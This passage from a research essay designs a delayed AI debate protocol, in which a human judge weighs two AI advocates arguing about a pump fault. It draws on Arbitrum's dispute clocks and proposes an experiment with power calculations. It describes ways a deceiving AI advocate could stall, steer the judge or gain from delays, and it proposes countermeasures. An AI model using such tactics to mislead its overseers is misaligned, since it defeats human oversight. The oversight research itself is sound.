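| Next Monday, only if she has changed her mind | Submits one more reply of up to 500 words | Decides |

### From sealed openings to a verdict

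Neither advocate sees the other's opening before noon on Monday. The experimental support for this rule is indirect, because it comes from the AI judges that favoured the second speaker. Advocates can't answer each other in sealed openings, but the openings can still inform a judge. In the Claude 2 experiments, each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's. A trained AI judge reached 77.7% accuracy with these speeches, compared with 67.0% for a similarly trained judge that saw only the question and the two answers.

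The organiser also releases each pair of replies together, so Ines can't see who took longer and neither side gains from being heard more recently. The mock-trial experiment showed that a side can gain this way, but nobody has tested joint release as a remedy.

After each release, the advocates copy their main claims word for word from their speeches into a log. Nobody can edit an old entry. An advocate who changes position has to add a line withdrawing the earlier claim.

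| Side | Claim | Evidence | State on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | "The controller restarted 40 seconds after the update." | System log, line 8112 | Accepted by both |
| Sensor | "The readings drifted for three weeks." | Maintenance file, page 6 | Disputed |
| Sensor | "The update never reached this controller." | None | Withdrawn |

The best experimental support for the log comes from the game with handwritten digits, where early commitment hurt the liar. For human judges, only argument supports the log, though Miller's overlooked correction in the Covid-19 debate shows what can go wrong without one.

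Each advocate also marks the entry in the other side's case that it considers decisive. This borrows from Jiang and colleagues, whose experts looked for the source of their disagreement. A deceiver doesn't want to help find that source, but because the opponent chooses the entry, the deceiver at least can't steer Ines towards a harmless one in its own case.

Ines gives a probability for each answer before she reads anything, and again after each release. The first probability records how strongly she already believed each answer. Carro and colleagues found that judges who started with less confidence gained more from a debate. On Friday she gives one probability after the last replies and another after rereading all six speeches and the log. Experimental evidence supports this review, but it comes from auditors rather than debate judges. She never gives a probability between one side's speech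 and the other's, because provisional ratings strengthened the recency effect in the Polish experiment.

The advocates see the judge's questions but not her probabilities. Debaters at New York University saw both, which could help a liar as well as an honest debater. Hiding the probabilities is a judgment call, with no direct evidence for or against it.

If the answer Ines favours changes between Wednesday and Friday, there is one more round. Michael and colleagues proposed a similar rule to keep judges from stopping too soon, but their evidence is observational and they did not test the rule. If she switches again on the second Monday, she can declare the contest undecided. The Claude 2 project's plan for debate also allows this, so that judges don't have to choose between two arguments they can't follow.

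The last rules concern outside help. Correspondence chess players can use engines and books but can't ask other people for advice. Ines may consult manuals and any page an advocate cites, but she can't ask a colleague or another AI system which report is right, because the advocates couldn't respond to advice they never saw. If she finds something important, she sends it to both advocates. They get equal, fixed amounts of computation for each speech, so a deceiver can't use a two-day gap to prepare more. The case for these limits rests on reasoning rather than evidence. The organiser can enforce the limit on computation but has to trust Ines to follow the other rules.

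### What an advocate can gain by stalling

With joint release, an advocate gains nothing by submitting a reply just before the deadline instead of two days earlier. Other kinds of stalling can still work. An advocate might miss a deadline and ask for an extension, hoping that Ines forgets the other side's case or loses patience, or raise a new objection in every round so that the contest never seems ready for a verdict.

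A chess clock limits the length of the whole contest, whereas a deadline for each speech doesn't if the number of speeches is unlimited. If each advocate has three days in total and Ines has one, the contest ends within seven days, however many turns they take. The pump protocol limits the contest by allowing at most four rounds on fixed dates.

The organiser must also decide what happens when someone runs out of time. One working example is the Arbitrum blockchain, where large sums of money depend on clocks and forfeits.

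### How Arbitrum settles a dispute

Arbitrum reduces the load on Ethereum, a larger blockchain, by processing transactions for it. About once an hour, someone posts a claim about the results on Ethereum and backs it with a deposit. Ethereum accepts the claim without repeating the calculation if nobody objects within about a week.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes Arbitrum's original dispute procedure and its replacement. In the original, much as in Alice's prime count, the two sides keep halving the disputed calculation until they disagree about only one step, which Ethereum can check.

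Each side has a clock that runs only during its turn. A side whose clock reaches zero loses the dispute and its deposit. Each clock starts with one *challenge period*, which has to cover the few hours needed to make the moves, plus about a week in case an attacker stops an honest party's moves from reaching Ethereum. One dispute can therefore take two challenge periods, or about two weeks.

A group of attackers could make the process much longer. One attacker would back a false result while the others backed the true one. Because each participant could take part in only one dispute at a time, the first attacker could dispute with its own partners, who would use up their clocks and lose on purpose, before any honest party got a turn. With *N* attackers, this could take about 2*N* challenge periods and cost *N* deposits. Five attackers could delay the process by about ten weeks. Arbitrum therefore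 allowed only approved participants.

Arbitrum has used the replacement, BoLD, on its main network since 12 February 2025. BoLD gives timers to claims rather than people. A claim's timer runs while no rival claim contradicts it and stops when one appears. If someone splits the claim into two parts, each part gets its own timer, and

credit for a claim = its own unchallenged time + the lower credit of its two parts.

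Suppose a claim stands unchallenged for one day before someone disputes it and it is split in half. If one half then goes unchallenged for six days and the other for two, the claim has three days of credit, which is its own one day plus the lower of the two halves' figures. Using the lower figure keeps a false claim from winning just because one half is true, since an honest participant keeps challenging the false half and it gains little credit. If the dispute reaches a single step, a valid proof gives that step unlimited credit. The first claim to reach a fixed amount of credit wins.

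Participants also have to commit at the start to every intermediate result, not just the final one. This leaves only one correct way to split a true claim, so if one honest participant goes offline, another can take over without any communication between them, as Arbitrum notes. All disputes run in parallel, so more attackers don't prolong the process. It lasts at most two challenge periods, which Arbitrum gives as up to 14 days, with seven for someone to object and seven to settle the dispute.

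### Paying for a delay

An attacker can still buy a delay by backing a false claim and losing the deposit. Arbitrum set the deposit with this in mind. In October 2024 its users had about $3.4 billion that they might want to withdraw, and at 5% annual interest one more week of waiting would cost them

$3.4 billion × 5% ÷ 52 ≈ $3.27 million.

The recommended deposit is 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. At the price Arbitrum used elsewhere in its calculations, that was about $9.2 million, nearly three times the cost to users. Further deposits are required as a dispute narrows. Arbitrum estimates that attackers would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend.

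An attacker could also bribe the people who choose which transactions go into each block on Ethereum, so that they leave out the defender's moves. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, work out the price in a simple model. The defender has a budget *D* and must get *N* moves accepted within *T* blocks. In each block the defender offers a fee, and the attacker can keep the move out by paying at least as much. The attacker can guarantee a win if its budget is at least

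*D* × (*T* − *N* + 1) ÷ *N*.

The defender can do no better than offer *D* ÷ *N* every time. To leave room for fewer than *N* moves, the attacker has to pay that price to keep the defender out of *T* − *N* + 1 blocks. For ten moves, the attacker needs 9.1 times the defender's budget if there are 100 blocks, but only a tenth of the defender's budget if there are ten, because the defender then needs every block.

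The pump protocol would have the same weakness if each advocate had to submit its speech at exactly noon, because a server failure at that moment could block a submission even if nobody had been bribed. The organiser should therefore accept drafts at any time after the previous release, let advocates replace them, and use each advocate's latest draft at the deadline.

### When the judge is a person

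Arbitrum can afford strict forfeits because an honest participant who moves in time always wins. Ethereum can check the last step, and many people have a reason to step in if one participant disappears. In Ines's contest, a forfeit says who was late, which is weak evidence about a pump. Suppose judges get 84% of completed debates right, but one debate in ten ends in a forfeit, with either side equally likely to be late. Accuracy falls to

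0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 50% = 80.6%.

It would be better to leave a missed speech blank and let Ines read the other one. If an advocate's server has failed, a new copy of the model can continue from the full record, though not as smoothly as on Arbitrum, because an argument in ordinary language has no single correct next move. An advocate should lose only after missing two deadlines, and the organiser should record losses by missed deadline separately.

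An unanswered claim is also weaker evidence here than on Arbitrum. Any honest participant there can challenge a false claim, so a week without a challenge is good evidence that the claim is true. An advocate limited to 500 words may leave a claim unanswered for lack of space. Ines should ask about an important unanswered entry before counting it against anyone.

Deposits don't work well for AI advocates either, because an AI has no money to lose. If the debates are part of its training, the developer could reduce its reward for each missed deadline. Human advocates could pay a deposit, but this would favour those who can afford to lose it.

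Finally, a human judge can stall. Some judges at New York University put off disputes because they were confusing, which a program never does. Ines needs deadlines too, and a reserve judge should be ready to take over from the record if she misses one by more than a day. The reserve would have to read everything from the beginning, which would take a lot of time.

### What a week costs

No published figures seem to exist for how long judges spend on debates like this one. The estimates below assume that Ines reads 100 words a minute and that the models need ten minutes to write each round of replies. In the live version, she decides right after the last replies.

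| Ines's time, in minutes | Live | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 4,000 words of argument | 40 | 40 |
| Writing questions, probabilities and a verdict | 20 | 20 |
| Waiting for replies | 20 | 0 |
| Remembering the case on Wednesday and Friday | 0 | 30 |
| Checking claims | 0 | 60 |
| Rereading everything | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 190 |
| Time to a verdict | Under two hours | Monday to Friday, or a week with an extra round |

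The judges in the Covid-19 debate earned about $50 an hour. At that rate, Ines's time would cost about $67 with live turns and $158 with delayed turns. If delay raised accuracy by five percentage points, each additional correct verdict would cost about $1,800 in judge time.

Most of the difference comes from checking and rereading, not from the delay itself. Ines could debate live in the morning and spend the afternoon with the transcript. This would take 180 minutes and give a verdict the same day. Because AI advocates answer in minutes, this may be the better choice unless she needs several days to get information, such as the result of a sensor test. The delayed version's one other advantage is that she can use what she finds on Tuesday to question the advocates on Wednesday.

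The company could also spend the money on more judges. Three live judges would need four hours in total, not much more than one delayed judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, groups that combined their answers by weighted voting went from 45.8% correct before a debate to 65.3% after it, a slightly larger gain than single judges made. The groups and the single judges were different people, so the comparison only suggests that extra judges might help.

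### The missing experiment

To find out whether delay helps, researchers need many questions like the one about the pump, but with known answers. Engineers could plant faults in test systems and save the logs. Copies of one model would then defend the true cause and a plausible false one, and the researchers would randomly vary three things:

- The rounds take place in a single sitting or two days apart.
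- The advocates write each round simultaneously, or one sees the other's speech first.
- The judge can reread earlier speeches, or sees each speech once and keeps only personal notes.

The experiment has eight combinations of conditions. The judge always receives both speeches of a round together and decides right after the last round, so turn order doesn't change how old the speeches are. Every judge gets two hours of working time, because delayed judges might otherwise do better just by working longer. The advocates also get the same amount of computation in every condition, so any effect of delay comes from the judge. A later experiment could give the advocates more computation during the gaps to measure what rehearsal adds.

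Judges should be able to answer "undecided", so that the researchers can count honest and dishonest wins separately. These invented results show why.

| Per 100 debates | Live | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| True side wins | 80 | 70 |
| False side wins | 15 | 15 |
| Undecided | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy falls by ten points with delayed turns because judges are less willing to decide. Deceivers win no more often. The researchers should count each abandoned debate under the condition in which it began. When the advocates take turns, the honest one should speak first in half of the debates, and the researchers should report results separately for each speaking position.

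The number of debates needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. If accuracy is *p*₁ in one condition and *p*₂ in the other, each condition needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers need about 256 debates in each condition to tell 84% from 74%, the results for human debate and consultancy at New York University. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so they need about 940 to tell 84% from 79%.

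The smaller difference may be the realistic one. Suppose delay hurts only judges who can't reread.

| Judge accuracy | Live | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Can reread | 84% | 84% |
| Sees each speech once | 84% | 74% |
| Average | 84% | 79% |

Detecting the average effect takes about 1,880 debates, or 470 in each of the four groups. That is also just enough to test whether the loss is larger for judges who can't reread. At two hours per debate and $50 an hour, the judges would cost $188,000. A team with less money could begin with only the judges who can't reread. If their loss is ten points, 512 debates would probably be enough to detect it, at a cost of about $51,000.

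Consultancy would need its own sample, because only half of the consultants lie. To detect a drop in a deceiver's success rate from 40% to 30%, researchers need about 353 dishonest consultancies per condition, or about 706 per condition including the honest ones.

These figures assume that verdicts are independent, but some judges are better than others. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each judge a single debate, which requires many recruits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges completed an average of 8.8 debate tasks each. Michael and colleagues' estimate of the differences between judges implies a correlation of about 0.03 between two verdicts by the same person. If each judge handled eight debates, all in the same condition, the required sample would rise from 256 to about 305. Giving every judge both live and delayed debates would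 avoid most of this increase, as long as no judge saw the same logs twice.
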